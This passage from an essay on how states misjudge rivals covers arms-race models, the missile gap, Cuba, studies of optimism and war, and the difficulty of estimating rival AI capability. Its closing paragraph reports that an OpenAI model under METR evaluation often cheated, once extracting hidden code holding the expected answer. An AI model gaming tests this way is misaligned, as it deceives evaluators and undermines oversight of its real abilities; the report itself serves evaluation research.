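Failing to notice a rival's rise doesn't always change what a state does. Bas and Coe think the record suggests that by 2001 American intelligence believed North Korea had obtained nuclear weapons in the mid-1990s. If so, the United States never thought after 1994 that the programme was close to success but unfinished, which is when their model predicts an attack. But Debs and Monteiro argue that a preventive war would have been very costly, and that North Korean nuclear weapons would change relatively little because the United States already had few military options there. By their reasoning, the United States probably would not have attacked even with earlier warning.

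## Arms races built on wrong estimates

A state that fears a rival's growing strength can build up its own forces instead of attacking, and the rival may respond by building more too. Such an arms race can begin even when both sides' estimates are accurate, but overestimates lead them to build more, and large enough overestimates can keep the race going for as long as both sides can pay for it.

### How an overestimate feeds on itself

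The British scientist Lewis Fry Richardson described arms races with equations in which each side arms in response to the other's forces. In a simplified version with invented numbers, countries A and B each want 40 missiles, plus one more for every two they believe the other has. If both count correctly, each settles at 80, because 40 plus half of 80 is 80.

Now suppose each side overestimates the other's arsenal by 20 percent. A thinks B has 96 missiles when it has 80, so A builds up to 88, and B does the same. Each then thinks the other's 88 missiles are about 106 and builds up to about 93. The increases get smaller, and both sides level off at 100.

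| Each side's error about the other | Missiles wanted per actual rival missile | Level at which both settle |
|---|---|---|
| 20% too low | 0.4 | 67 |
| None | 0.5 | 80 |
| 20% too high | 0.6 | 100 |
| 60% too high | 0.8 | 200 |
| 80% too high | 0.9 | 400 |
| 100% too high | 1.0 | none |

In a simple model, each side wants *c* missiles regardless of its rival, plus *k* more for each missile it believes the rival has. If both sides overestimate the other's missiles by a fraction *e*, each settles at *c*/(1 − *k*(1 + *e*)) missiles, provided *k*(1 + *e*) is below 1. If *c* is 40, *k* is 0.5 and each side believes the other has twice as many missiles as it does, each always wants 40 more than the other has, so no level can satisfy both.

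An error matters less if only one side makes it. If A counts twice as many missiles as B has, but B counts correctly, A settles at 160 missiles and B at 120. B still ends up with 40 more than it would have wanted if A had also counted correctly.

An error of a fixed size is also less dangerous than one that grows with the rival's force. If each side starts with 80 missiles and always overestimates the other's force by 20, both settle at 100, the number each wrongly believed the other had at the start. An analyst who looked back at the original estimate might conclude that it had been correct.

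### When restraint looks like a threat

These equations leave out what each side thinks the other intends. *Mistrust, misperception, and misunderstanding* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky, 2024) distinguishes three kinds of imperfect information that can lead to conflict. Mistrust is uncertainty about an adversary's preferences or capabilities. Misperception here means faulty observation of an adversary's actions, which is narrower than the usual sense of a false belief. Misunderstanding is uncertainty about what the adversary has observed or how much it trusts one's own side.

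The paper illustrates these terms with ancient Sparta and Athens. Sparta might mistrust Athens because it doesn't know how strong the Athenian navy is. It might observe Athens wrongly if an Athenian ally acted more aggressively than the leaders in Athens wanted. And the two might misunderstand each other if Sparta saw an Athenian naval build-up as aggression, while Athens thought it was only upholding the status quo and assumed that Sparta agreed. The paper gives a similar example from 2022, when Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. Most Americans thought the visit was consistent with the status quo, but China saw it as a significant escalation.

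Their basic model has two states that each choose whether to hold back or arm. A normal state prefers to hold back if its rival does, but a bad state always arms. Suppose a normal state gets a payoff of 1 if both hold back, 0.5 if only it arms, 0 if both arm and −1 if only its rival arms. If it expects a normal rival to hold back and thinks the rival is bad with probability *p*, its expected payoff is 1 − 2*p* from holding back and 0.5(1 − *p*) from arming. Holding back is better only if *p* is below one-third.

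Peace requires trust on both sides. If A thinks B is probably bad, A will arm. B may be certain that A is normal, but if B knows about A's fear, B will expect A to arm and will arm too. Even two states that trust each other may arm if each expects the other to do so.

Now suppose A chooses first and B watches, but B has a 10 percent chance of wrongly seeing A arm when A has held back. B initially puts the chance that A is bad at 20 percent. Of 100 states like A, 20 are bad and visibly arm, and B wrongly sees 8 of the 80 normal ones arming. So if B sees A arming, it should raise its estimate that A is bad to 20 in 28, or 71 percent, and arm too. A normal A and a normal B can therefore end up in a conflict that neither wanted, even though B reasoned correctly from what it saw.

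A also has to consider this risk when deciding whether to arm. Suppose A thinks there is a 40 percent chance that B is bad. A will still hold back if B misreads restraint 10 percent of the time, but it will arm if the error rate is 30 percent, because holding back is then too likely to leave it exposed. Acemoglu and Wolitzky find that when such errors are rare, moving in turn can make peace easier than moving at the same time, because the second state can see restraint and respond to it.

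When the game is repeated and both states can see when one has misread the other, two normal states eventually learn to trust each other and stay at peace. If the errors are private, one error can lead to a permanent conflict, because a state that held back and then sees its rival arm can't tell whether the rival is hostile or is responding to something it thought it saw. If the states remember only a limited part of the past, they may alternate between long periods of peace and conflict.

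The political scientist Andrew Kydd, who developed much of the formal theory of spirals, found that tragic conflicts between states that only want security are probably a small share of all conflicts, especially as information improves. Acemoglu and Wolitzky reply that this doesn't necessarily hold when states interact repeatedly. Even very rare errors can then leave a substantial chance of tragic conflict, presumably because they have many opportunities to occur. However, their model of repeated interaction assumes that states care only about the current round, so a state never accepts a risk now to gain trust later.

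Kydd studied that possibility in his reassurance game. Suppose the states in the example above choose at the same time in each of two rounds, and a normal state expects other normal states to hold back in the first. If it holds back too, it learns whether its rival is normal and, if so, can have peace in the second round. If it arms, even a normal rival will treat it as bad from then on. When both rounds count equally, holding back is worthwhile if the chance of a bad rival is below 60 percent, compared with 33 percent in the single round. This assumes that bad states never pretend to be normal, which in practice they might.

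Kydd also studied states that arm in secret before they bargain. According to a summary by Emery-Xu and colleagues, he found that states with a reputation for relatively low capability tend to do this to get better terms. Being seen as weak can thus give a state a reason to become stronger in secret, and a rival government that knows this may distrust signs of weakness.

### The race against a German bomb

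In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter to President Franklin Roosevelt warning that Germany might develop an atomic bomb. The United States later began the Manhattan Project, largely from fear that Germany would succeed first. The German programme never came close to a weapon. Emery-Xu and colleagues think uncertainty about German progress partly explains why the American project favoured speed over safety. Einstein told Newsweek in 1947 that he would have done nothing for the bomb had he known that Germany would fail.

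He could not have known this in 1939, so his regret doesn't show that the advice was wrong. Germany had excellent physicists, and a German monopoly on nuclear weapons might have decided the war. If the harm to the Allies from such a monopoly would have been 100 times the cost of the Manhattan Project, then reducing the chance of a monopoly by more than one percentage point was enough to make the project worthwhile.

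This defence is stronger for starting the project than for continuing it. By the end of 1944 an Allied intelligence mission had found that Germany was nowhere near a bomb, and Germany surrendered in May 1945. The United States carried on and tested its first bomb that July. It was still fighting Japan, had already paid most of the project's cost, and could expect the weapon to be useful against other rivals. Accurate intelligence in 1942 or 1943, when the project was still small, might have made more difference.

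### Sputnik and the missile gap

The Soviet Union announced a successful test of an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) in August 1957 and launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, that October. *Closing the Missile Gap* (Parkinson and Potter, 1975), a declassified CIA history, reports that American intelligence drafted its first estimate of the Soviet missile programme in 1954, but that policymakers and analysts only began to worry in 1957 that the programme had overtaken their own. Morgan (2023) recounts that disastrous attempts to catch up quickly, such as a satellite rocket that exploded on its launch pad, added to the feeling of inferiority. Presidents Eisenhower and Kennedy both accelerated the American space programme.

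Discovering an underestimate can start an arms race. Suppose that in the missile example B counts correctly, but A believes B has only half its actual force. A settles at 57 missiles and B at 69, both below the 80 that each would have if A also counted correctly. When A learns the truth, it wants 74, so it suddenly builds 17 more, and both sides eventually reach 80. If A instead overreacts to the shock and overestimates B by 50 percent, A ends up with 112 and B with 96, well above the level that accurate counting would have produced.

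After Sputnik, American analysts relied too heavily on the launch to estimate how many missiles the Soviet Union would deploy. It was good evidence only that Soviet engineers could build a very powerful rocket. The first Soviet ICBM, which the Americans called the SS-6, worked well for launching spacecraft but was awkward as a weapon, because it needed enormous support facilities and used a supercooled fuel that could not stay in the missile for long.

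Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev encouraged the fear. In February 1959 he announced that his country had organized mass production of ICBMs, and CIA analysts accepted this as fact in a paper that June. There was already evidence against a crash programme. A panel of outside experts had expected 20 to 30 more test flights between November 1958 and the following July, but counted only 15 by August 1959. The panel concluded that the Soviet pace was "deliberate", though it still thought there could be 400 to 500 missiles by late 1962.

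The table compares the estimate American agencies approved in February 1960 with the number of launchers later analysis found. Parkinson and Potter report both.

| Date | Actual launchers | Air Force forecast | Most agencies' forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1960 | 4 | 35 | 35 |
| Mid-1961 | 4 | 185 | 140–200 |
| Mid-1962 | 38 | 385 | 250–350 |
| Mid-1963 | 91 | 640 | 350–450 |

Even the low end of the forecast for mid-1961 was 35 times too high. The analysts knew that the Soviet Union was still testing the SS-6 and inferred that it would deploy the missile widely, not knowing that Soviet leaders had decided to build only a few and wait for a better one.

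By April 1960, American intelligence analysts had examined about 95 suspected Soviet launch areas and confirmed only the test range. Judging by the American programme, a force of 500 missiles might have needed as many as 500,000 construction workers, who would have been hard to hide. The Air Force took the lack of evidence to mean that American intelligence was looking in the wrong places. This was hard to refute because U-2 spy planes had not photographed large parts of the Soviet Union, and their flights over it ended when Soviet forces shot one down on 1 May 1960.

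That August the agencies could not agree on a forecast for mid-1963. The Army and Navy predicted 200 missiles, the director of the CIA 400 and the Air Force 700. Parkinson and Potter think the dissenting footnotes served each service's short-term interests.

Analysts then gained much better sources. The first usable satellite photographs of the Soviet Union arrived in August 1960, and from April 1961 Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet military intelligence officer, told his American and British handlers that the missile gap was a hoax. The main estimate of current Soviet strength was still 50 to 100 launchers in June 1961, but it fell to 10 to 25 by September, after satellites had photographed missile sites. *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961, declassified; Office of the Historian) calls this a "sharp downward revision" and forecasts 75 to 125 launchers for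 mid-1963, a range that contains the later count of 91. The Air Force dissented again and predicted about 250.

### Why the build-up continued after the correction

Kennedy had emphasized the missile gap in his 1960 election campaign. According to *The Cuban Missile Crisis* (Kahan and Long, 1972), his administration tripled the rate at which the United States built Polaris missile submarines and doubled its capacity to produce Minuteman ICBMs. It did not reverse these decisions after the gap disappeared. Defense Secretary Robert McNamara explained that the missiles were a "hedge" because the Soviet Union could still produce many ICBMs in the near future.

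The simple model shows how a temporary error can have this lasting effect. Suppose B has 80 missiles but convinces A that it has 160. A builds up to 120, and B responds by building up to 100. If A learns that B has only 100, it needs only 90 itself. But if A keeps all 120, perhaps because it has already paid for them, B has no reason to go below 100.

It isn't clear how much of the American build-up the error caused. Roswell Gilpatric, McNamara's deputy, recalled in an interview with the Boston broadcaster WGBH that McNamara had told reporters his findings about the gap early in 1961, which embarrassed the White House. The administration therefore had doubts about the gap while it was still planning its forces. But until September its intelligence agencies could not rule out a substantial Soviet force, so uncertainty may have driven the build-up as much as a false belief did.

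The armed services had their own reasons to want more missiles. In *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Roswell Gilpatric* (American Archive of Public Broadcasting, 1986), Gilpatric says that the Air Force first wanted several thousand Minutemen, then asked for 2,000, and strongly resented the decision to recommend 1,000. He thought this was partly because it feared the Navy was getting ahead. The missile gap probably made a large programme easier to justify, but this rivalry would have existed without it.

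### From the missile gap to Cuba

In October 1961 Gilpatric publicly contradicted Khrushchev's claims. According to the extracts in Time's *Our Real Strength*, he said that even after a surprise attack the United States could do at least as much damage as the Soviet Union could by striking first. Real Time 1960s' *Kennedy spokesman anyone who attacks U.S. will be destroyed* reports that he also said the Iron Curtain was "not so impenetrable" that Americans had to believe the Kremlin's boasts. A year later American aircraft photographed Soviet missiles in Cuba.

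Kahan and Long connect these events. The exposure showed Soviet leaders that the United States could both count and locate their few vulnerable missiles, and they began to fear an American first strike. It also ended a bluff that had given Khrushchev some of the political benefits of a large force without the expense. He still did not want to pay for a crash ICBM programme. The Soviet Union already had many medium-range missiles, which could reach the United States from Cuba. Placing them there would improve the balance faster and more cheaply than building ICBMs.

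In *Deterrence and the Cold War*, Lebow and Stein (1995) cite Soviet officials who said that the American build-up, missiles in Turkey and assertions of nuclear superiority had made them increasingly insecure. Lebow and Stein argue that Khrushchev's own false claims had prompted Kennedy to expand the build-up, and so helped create the threat that Khrushchev later tried to counter in Cuba.

The speech itself is harder to blame. Khrushchev had always known how few missiles he had, so he learned from it only that the Americans knew too. The balance would have worried him even without the speech. According to *The Real Cuban Missile Crisis* (Schwarz, 2013), the Soviet Union had 36 ICBMs at the time of the crisis and the United States had 203, while American long-range bombers had 3,104 nuclear warheads and Soviet bombers had 392.

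Khrushchev may have had other motives. He said he wanted to protect Cuba from an American invasion, and he may have hoped to gain leverage over Berlin or repair his prestige at home. Air Force Magazine (2012) describes his belief that Kennedy was weak as fundamental to the decision. If so, he misjudged Kennedy's resolve but was right about American missile strength.

Keeping quiet might also have been dangerous. During the Berlin crisis in the autumn of 1961, American officials feared that Khrushchev would take greater risks if he thought they still believed in the missile gap. Gilpatric recalled that his speech was meant partly to convince Khrushchev that the United States would stand firm. The speech may therefore have lowered the risk in Berlin while contributing to the later crisis in Cuba. Exposing the Soviet Union's weakness probably mattered, but the real imbalance, which the American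 build-up was widening, seems a more important cause of the Cuban crisis.

The race continued after the Soviet Union withdrew its missiles from Cuba. In *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–4–63* (1963), American analysts judged that Soviet leaders were far from willing to accept strategic inferiority. A later estimate, also published by the Office of the Historian, put the Soviet force at 205 to 235 ICBM launchers in mid-1964. Three years earlier, the Soviet Union had four.

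### Whether arms races lead to war

Edward Grey, Britain's foreign secretary in 1914, later argued that each side saw the other's arms purchases before the First World War as hostile, and that this intensified the arms race. The Cold War superpowers, by contrast, armed for decades without fighting each other directly. Researchers have therefore looked for a pattern across many cases.

Studies of whether arms races make war more likely have had mixed results, according to the review by Emery-Xu and colleagues. Early work by Richardson, and by Michael Wallace in 1979 and 1982, found that wars were more common where states had armed rapidly. Michael Horn found in 1987 that brief periods of rapid arming did not raise the risk. Susan Sample found in 1997 that most arms races were associated with a higher chance of conflict, but that those involving nuclear build-ups or bitter rivals were not.

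A correlation between arms races and war doesn't show that the races caused the wars, because hostile states are more likely both to arm and to fight. Suppose that 50 of 100 disputes between bitter rivals lead to war, as do 10 of 100 disputes between other states. Arms races occur in 60 of the disputes between rivals and 10 of the others, but they don't change the chance of war within either group. War will then follow 31 of the 70 disputes with an arms race (44 percent) and 29 of the 130 without one (22 percent), so arms races would appear to double the risk of war.

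In this example the difference disappears when a researcher looks only at bitter rivals, which resembles part of Sample's result. But she still found an association in most other races, so long-standing hostility can't easily explain the whole pattern. Arms races may also precede wars because states arm when they already expect to fight. And an arms race may prevent a war by making an attack look too harmful to the attacker, though wars that didn't happen are hard to count.

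Sometimes there is more direct evidence that arming contributed to a war. Lebow and Stein argue that Israel's purchase of new fighters and bombers helped convince President Anwar Sadat of Egypt to attack in 1973 rather than wait. He knew that Egypt was weaker and expected the balance to get worse, which gave him a preventive motive. He was also under strong domestic pressure to recover the Sinai Peninsula and had lost hope in diplomacy, so the Israeli build-up helps to explain the timing of his attack better than his reasons for it.

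We can't tell from this evidence how often misperception is to blame. Sadat apparently understood the military balance quite well, and weapon counts don't show what each government believed about the other's arsenal. A researcher would need the governments' own estimates to distinguish races built on wrong estimates from races between well-informed enemies. The declassified American documents provide these for the missile gap, but governments rarely publish such records until decades later, if at all.

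## What statistics and experiments show

Open archives don't always reveal what a government believed. Lindsey (2016), in *Essays on Information and Conflict*, notes that after nearly a century of research, historians still disagree about whether German leaders in 1914 expected a quick, decisive victory in the west. Some researchers have therefore studied things they can observe instead, such as secret treaties, the outcomes of naval battles or the choices of players in a wargame.

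### Why misperception is hard to measure

Sometimes historians can find no estimate because the government never made one. In one of Lindsey's models, a state can gain by not learning how a war would go. If it knew its prospects were poor, its rival could expect it to back down when resisted. Because it hasn't checked, it might fight, which makes its threat more credible.

Even a well-documented estimate is hard to judge after a single war. Suppose a general puts his chance of winning at 70 percent before each of ten battles and wins only five. He may have been too confident, but a general whose estimates were exactly right would also win five or fewer about 15 percent of the time. Bad luck would be a very unlikely explanation for winning only fifty of a hundred such battles, but few generals fight that many.

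Researchers also need a standard for calling a belief a misperception. Jervis distinguishes between whether a belief turned out to be true and whether it was reasonable given the information available at the time. A belief can meet one standard and fail the other. The analyst in the earlier example who put the chance of a secret weapons programme at 31 percent reasoned correctly, whether or not the building contained one. A colleague who was certain of the programme may have been right by luck.

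Researchers studying the same wars could also disagree about how many involved misperception, because definitions of the term differ. The widespread belief in 1914 that the war would be short counts as a misperception under Jervis's broad definition. Under Levy's narrower one in *Misperception and the Causes of War*, it would count only to the extent that it came from a false belief about the armies of the time.

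Levy also insists that researchers fix the date at which they compare a belief with the facts, because acting on a belief can change the facts. A state that wrongly thinks its neighbour is hostile may arm itself and so make the neighbour hostile. A researcher who checks a year later would then find the belief accurate. Even when a false belief precedes an attack, it may not have caused the attack, because a severe crisis may have produced both.

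The most serious gap is in the study of peace. Jervis observes that scholars are drawn to conflict, so they know little about whether states on good terms see each other accurately. He suspects that these relationships depend more on routine and constraint than on accurate perception. Lindsey adds that archives generally contain much less about what leaders believed in crises that ended without war than in those that led to it.

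The combatants in both world wars paid too little attention to neutral states, although the later entry of the United States, and of the Soviet Union in the second war, did much to decide the outcome. Even such striking examples don't show that governments are usually too optimistic about neutrals. Jervis points out that other governments may have stayed at peace because they were pessimistic about neutrals, and nobody could tell whether they were right.

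### Hidden allies

In *Mutual Optimism as a Cause of Conflict* (2016), the political scientists Muhammet Bas and Robert Schub used secret alliances to study false optimism without directly observing leaders' beliefs. A secret alliance makes a state stronger than its opponent has reason to think.

In a simplified version of their method, states A and B each have a strength of 10, and B has a secret ally, also with a strength of 10. A doesn't know about the ally, so it puts its own chance of winning at 10 in 20, or 0.5. B counts 20 against 10 and correctly puts its own chance at 0.67. The true chances must add up to 1, but the two estimates add up to 1.17 because A underestimates B.

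Bas and Schub calculated such sums from the Composite Indicator of National Capability, the standard index of national strength, and a database that records which alliance provisions were secret. They assumed that each state also allows for secret allies its opponent might have. If neither state has secret allies but each suspects the other does, the sum can fall below 1. Bas and Schub then tested whether pairs of states with higher sums had more militarized disputes, after accounting for relative power, distance, type of government and alliances between the two states.

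According to Chicago Policy Review's *Causes of War*, raising the sum from 0.8 to 1.3 increased the chance of a dispute slightly, from 2.6 to 3.1 percent. That is five more disputes in every thousand cases, or an increase of about a fifth. The same summary gives a larger increase, from 2.7 to 4.3 percent, apparently from comparing cases with and without mutual optimism.

The range from 0.8 to 1.3 covers errors in both directions. At the low end, the two states together overestimate each other's support from hidden allies, and at the high end they underestimate it. If the effect is similar along the whole scale, overestimating this support makes a dispute slightly less likely. In the bargaining model, a sum of 1.3 means the two sides' estimates differ by 30 percentage points, which would rule out a settlement unless war was very costly. Most states in this position still had no dispute, presumably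 because they had little to fight over.

Bas and Schub illustrate their argument with the Bosnian crisis of 1908–09. Austria-Hungary annexed Bosnia and Herzegovina, and Serbia, which expected Russian support, resisted. In their account, Serbia didn't know that Germany had secretly committed itself to Austria-Hungary, so the two sides had very different expectations about a war. The crisis ended without a war, although Chicago Policy Review says that Serbia started one. Russia gave way in March 1909 under German pressure, and Serbia had to accept the annexation. The case therefore shows how an ally's secret commitment can prolong a dispute and how revealing that commitment can end it.

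The statistical result has weaknesses. Some secret alliances may never have come to light, and the database treats those states as having none, which could make the effect look smaller than it is. Carroll and Kenkel also found that the index of national strength is a poor guide to who wins, so the calculated estimates may differ a good deal from what governments believed.

Lindsey's more basic objection is that states may ally in secret because they already intend to fight, in which case the alliance would precede the dispute without causing it. The same problem affects a 2004 study by Lai, who found that crises were more likely to end in war when states mobilized their forces secretly. Having a secret ally might also lead to conflict in other ways, for example by making a state more willing to take risks.

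The result also doesn't show which side was too optimistic. In the example above, B judges the balance correctly. But a real government with a secret ally might overestimate how much that ally would help, and then both sides would be wrong. To distinguish these possibilities, Lindsey notes, researchers would have to look at how the conflicts turned out.

### Uncertainty as a substitute for error

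Lindsey reviews several studies that measured how uncertain the outcome of a war would be. Reed (2003) assumed that uncertainty is greatest when two states are about equally strong, and found that such states were more likely to fight. Slantchev (2004) used the same measure and found that wars between equals lasted longer. Chicago Policy Review's *Robert Schub*, a page of article summaries, describes the link between equal strength and conflict as the consensus until recently. But in 2014 Bas and Schub measured uncertainty about the global balance of military power, not just the balance between two states, and found that greater uncertainty was associated with less conflict.

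These results may not contradict each other, because equal strength can lead to war for reasons other than uncertainty. For instance, a state rarely challenges a rival it has no hope of beating, so evenly matched states may fight more often because each has a chance of winning. But a government that can't tell which other powers would join a war may hold back because it fears the worst case.

Neither measure captures misperception, since two governments can both be unsure who would win without either being wrong. Lindsey therefore thinks studies of uncertainty, though valuable, don't directly test whether optimism causes war.

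### Battles that a fleet could refuse

Lindsey's own test uses naval battles from the age of sail. An admiral who didn't like his chances could often sail away, though the enemy sometimes caught him. Some battles therefore happened because both sides chose to fight, and others because one side failed to escape.

Suppose fleet A has 12 ships and fleet B has 8. Everyone can count the ships, but only B's admiral knows how good his crews are. In 80 of 100 such encounters, his crews are ordinary, so he flees. A catches him in 40 of these and wins 36 times. In the other 20 encounters, B's crews are good enough to make up for having fewer ships, so he stays to fight, and each side wins 10 times. A's advantage in ships predicts the winner in 90 percent of the battles B tried to avoid, but in only half of the battles that both sides chose.

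A's admiral knows that a fleet that stands and fights is probably stronger than it looks, but he may still seek battle because he has a good chance of catching a weak fleet that tries to run. Lindsey's model differs in this way from the thought experiment of Fey and Ramsay (2007), in which either side could always avoid fighting, so optimism never led to war.

Lindsey tested the prediction on battles fought by the British navy. He reports that visible strength was not correlated with victory when both sides had chosen to fight. A crude measure of strength could produce the same result, so he also examined battles that one side could not avoid, where a good measure should predict the winner. He concluded that poor measurement was not the explanation. A Marginal Revolution blog post about the published article, *British naval commanders were somewhat rational in avoiding battles* (2019), states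 the conclusion cautiously in its title.

This is evidence against the simple explanation that commanders were overconfident. If B's admiral stayed to fight out of vanity when his crews were ordinary, he would usually lose, and the number of ships would predict the winner after all. The weaker-looking fleets that fought seem to have had good reasons to do so. Anyone who judged them only by their ships would have underestimated them, but the admirals themselves may not have misjudged their strength.

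It may be unwise to expect the same of governments. An admiral could see his opponent, had trained for this one decision and could often escape if he disliked the odds. A government deciding on war has much less information and may find it intolerable to back down. The result still helps explain why visible strength predicts the outcomes of wars so badly, since states that look weak often fight only when they know something that the index leaves out.

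### Overconfident players and officials

In a laboratory, researchers can ask people what they expect before those people decide whether to fight. Johnson, McDermott and colleagues (2006) did this with 200 volunteers in *Overconfidence in wargames*. Each volunteer led a fictitious country with newly discovered diamonds along a disputed border, according to The Decision Lab's *Overconfidence*.

The players predicted how they would rank among all 200. Accurate predictions would have averaged about 100th place. Those who made unprovoked attacks put themselves at 60th on average, and those who avoided war at 75th, so both groups were too confident, but the attackers more so. The players who expected to do best tended to do worst.

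Johnson and colleagues did not manipulate players' confidence, so the link may have another cause. For example, competitive people might both rate themselves highly and enjoy attacking. The players also predicted their overall rank rather than a particular rival's strength. Other experimenters have controlled what each player knows, but Lindsey objects that this bypasses the question of how leaders form their beliefs. He also doubts that people playing for small stakes decide as leaders do when thousands of lives are at risk.

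Researchers can more easily test whether real officials share the players' overconfidence. In *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, Friedman (2025) analysed 63,130 judgements by 1,894 military and civilian officials from more than forty NATO allies and partners. The officials were attending four advanced military education programmes, in Canada, Norway, the United States and the NATO Defense College, and in most classes more than 90 percent took part. Each official was given 30 to 40 statements, such as that NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined, and estimated the chance that each was true.

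Statements that the officials gave a 90 percent chance of being true were true only 57 percent of the time, and those they gave a 10 percent chance were true 32 percent of the time. Even when the officials were completely certain, they were wrong in more than a quarter of cases. Among officials who answered in words, 32 percent of the statements they called "almost certain" were false.

Friedman scored each answer by squaring its distance from the truth, so lower scores are better. An official who says 90 percent scores 0.01 if the statement is true and 0.81 if it is false. Someone who answered 50 percent to everything would score 0.25. The average official scored 0.28, and 68 percent did worse than 0.25. The officials knew something about the subjects, because the statements they thought more likely were true more often. But they were too certain, and 96 percent of them would have scored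 better if they had been less certain about every answer.

The officials were about as overconfident as 775 members of the public who took one of the same surveys, which makes it a little more plausible that Johnson's volunteers resemble people in government. The error was fairly easy to reduce. Officials who first spent about two minutes reading about earlier participants' overconfidence averaged 0.274, compared with 0.291 for those who didn't, though they still did worse than someone would have by always answering 50 percent.

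Friedman also found that officials were too ready to believe whatever statement he put to them. He asked some of them for the chance that Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, and others for the chance that ISIS had killed more than Boko Haram. The two groups' average answers should add up to 100 percent, but across 280 questions like these, they added up to 110 percent on average.

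This bias could lead to war if it affects how governments judge their chances. Suppose two rival governments' advisers each overestimate their own side's chance of winning by 5 percentage points. In the earlier bargaining example, where war costs each side 10 out of a prize of 100, this would shrink the bargaining range from 20 to 10. A settlement would still be possible, but another such error would leave almost no room for one.

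The same habit can make a government overestimate a rival. In 2002 American analysts asked whether Iraq was importing aluminium tubes to enrich uranium and concluded that it was, but the tubes were for conventional rockets. Friedman thinks that concentrating on the nuclear explanation may have made the error more likely, and recommends weighing several explanations at once. A readiness to believe can therefore make a rival look too weak or too strong, depending partly on which question the government asks.

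Studies of official forecasts have given mixed results. David Mandel and Alan Barnes examined 1,514 forecasts by Canadian intelligence analysts and found them underconfident. Nicholas Miller found that 199 American judgements about nuclear proliferation were at first quite overconfident but improved over time. The officials Friedman studied answered quickly, without consulting colleagues or doing research, so his results reflect their intuitions and not the quality of a finished intelligence report. He argues that intuitions still matter because leaders often rely on them.

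### Whether underestimates cause more wars

Historians have described many attackers who underestimated their victims, but a list of wars can't by itself show that underestimates make war more likely. Suppose a historian finds 45 wars in which the attacker underestimated its rival and 15 in which it overestimated its rival. The table shows two sets of crises that would both produce this record.

| | Number of crises | Wars | Share ending in war |
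|---|---|---|---|
| First set: underestimates | 300 | 45 | 15% |
| First set: overestimates | 300 | 15 | 5% |
| Second set: underestimates | 450 | 45 | 10% |
| Second set: overestimates | 150 | 15 | 10% |

In the first set, the two errors are equally common, but a crisis is three times as likely to end in war after an underestimate. In the second, underestimates are more common, but the direction of the error doesn't affect the risk of war. To tell the two sets apart, the historian would have to study the 540 crises that ended peacefully.

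Underestimates can also dominate the record of wars when governments have no general tendency to underestimate their rivals. Suppose a state always has an even chance of winning, and its generals are equally likely to estimate that chance at 30, 50 or 70 percent. If the state attacks only when the estimate is above 60 percent, every attack will follow an underestimate of the rival, although the generals are right on average. The underestimates do cause the attacks, but the overestimates are just as common and don't appear in the record because they lead to no attack.

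Hindsight may add to the imbalance, because observers can easily accuse an attacker that lost of underestimating its enemy, even if it judged its chances correctly.

A study of wars alone can still test whether something is a necessary condition of war. Levy suggests that military overconfidence may be one in some circumstances. A single war in those circumstances without overconfidence would refute this.

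The studies that look beyond wars suggest that underestimating a rival is more dangerous than overestimating one when a state is deciding whether to fight now. Disputes were somewhat more common when states had hidden allies, and the most confident players were the most likely to attack. But these correlations are modest and could have other explanations, and the naval battles suggest that people who choose to fight when the odds are visibly against them are sometimes right.

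Overestimates are harder to assess because they can either prevent or cause a war. A government may avoid war because it fears a rival's present strength, or start one because it fears the rival's future strength, as in Iraq. That war could also count as a case of underestimation, because the American government underestimated its cost. None of these studies compares governments' own estimates in wars with those in similar crises that stayed peaceful, so it is unknown how much more often underestimates lead to war.

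## How well AI developers and governments can judge each other

Historians waited decades for the records that showed how badly American analysts had misjudged the Soviet missile force. Evidence about AI can arrive much faster, because developers sell or give away many of their models and a rival can test them within days. But a developer's or country's AI capability also includes its unreleased models, its computing power, and what its armed forces and intelligence services do with AI. Outsiders can learn very little about military use.

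### What an outsider can see

Testers measure a released model with benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks. Some models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download the numbers that make up the model and run it on their own computers. Others are closed, so users can reach them only through an interface the developer controls.

An open-weight release also helps outsiders estimate how much computing power was used to train the model. The research organization Epoch AI labels its estimate for DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight Chinese model, "Confident". It labels its estimates for two closed models, OpenAI's GPT-5 and the Chinese company Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, "Speculative", and lists the figure for a third, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, as unknown. Most leading Chinese companies publish the weights of their best models and the leading American companies don't, so Chinese analysts may know less about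 American training than American analysts know about Chinese training.

Rivals can't test a model before its developer releases it. According to *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, an article in ChinaTalk, a newsletter about Chinese technology and policy, OpenAI and Anthropic often hold their best models internally for months, while Chinese labs tend to rush theirs out. Suppose an American lab finishes a model in January and releases it in May, and a Chinese lab finishes an equally good one in November and releases it at once. The release dates are six months apart, but the American lab was ten months ahead. To account for this, the article adds two months to the measured American lead, a figure it presents as a personal estimate. American companies can't test each other's unreleased models either.

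Outsiders can estimate total computing power more easily than they can tell how much of a company's share trains new models and how much serves customers. *The Myth of the AI Race* (2026), an article in Foreign Affairs, puts the American share of the world's AI computing power at about 70 percent and the Chinese share at about 10. ChinaTalk reports that the top American labs have about 16 times as much as the top Chinese labs, even counting what the Chinese labs rent abroad. Rented and smuggled chips make the Chinese total uncertain. Even well-informed people disagree about the hardware. In 2025 Jensen Huang, the head of the American chip company Nvidia, said that China was "right behind us", but Blablová and Rahman (2025), in *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, thought major bottlenecks remained.

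Governments publish little about how their soldiers and spies use AI. A tool that finds weaknesses in an enemy's network works best while the enemy doesn't know about those weaknesses, so it is what Green and Long call a clandestine capability. Government testers can only approximate such tools. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) have models attack a simulated company network with about 20 computers. The network has no active defenders, and its designers built in a route for the attack. Success in this test shows that a model could help an attacker, but not that any government uses it that way or that it would succeed against a well-defended target.

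### Why access doesn't settle the question

In June 2026 OpenAI let METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, examine GPT-5.6 Sol, including the raw text of its reasoning. METR (2026) tried to estimate the model's time horizon, the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. The model often cheated. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

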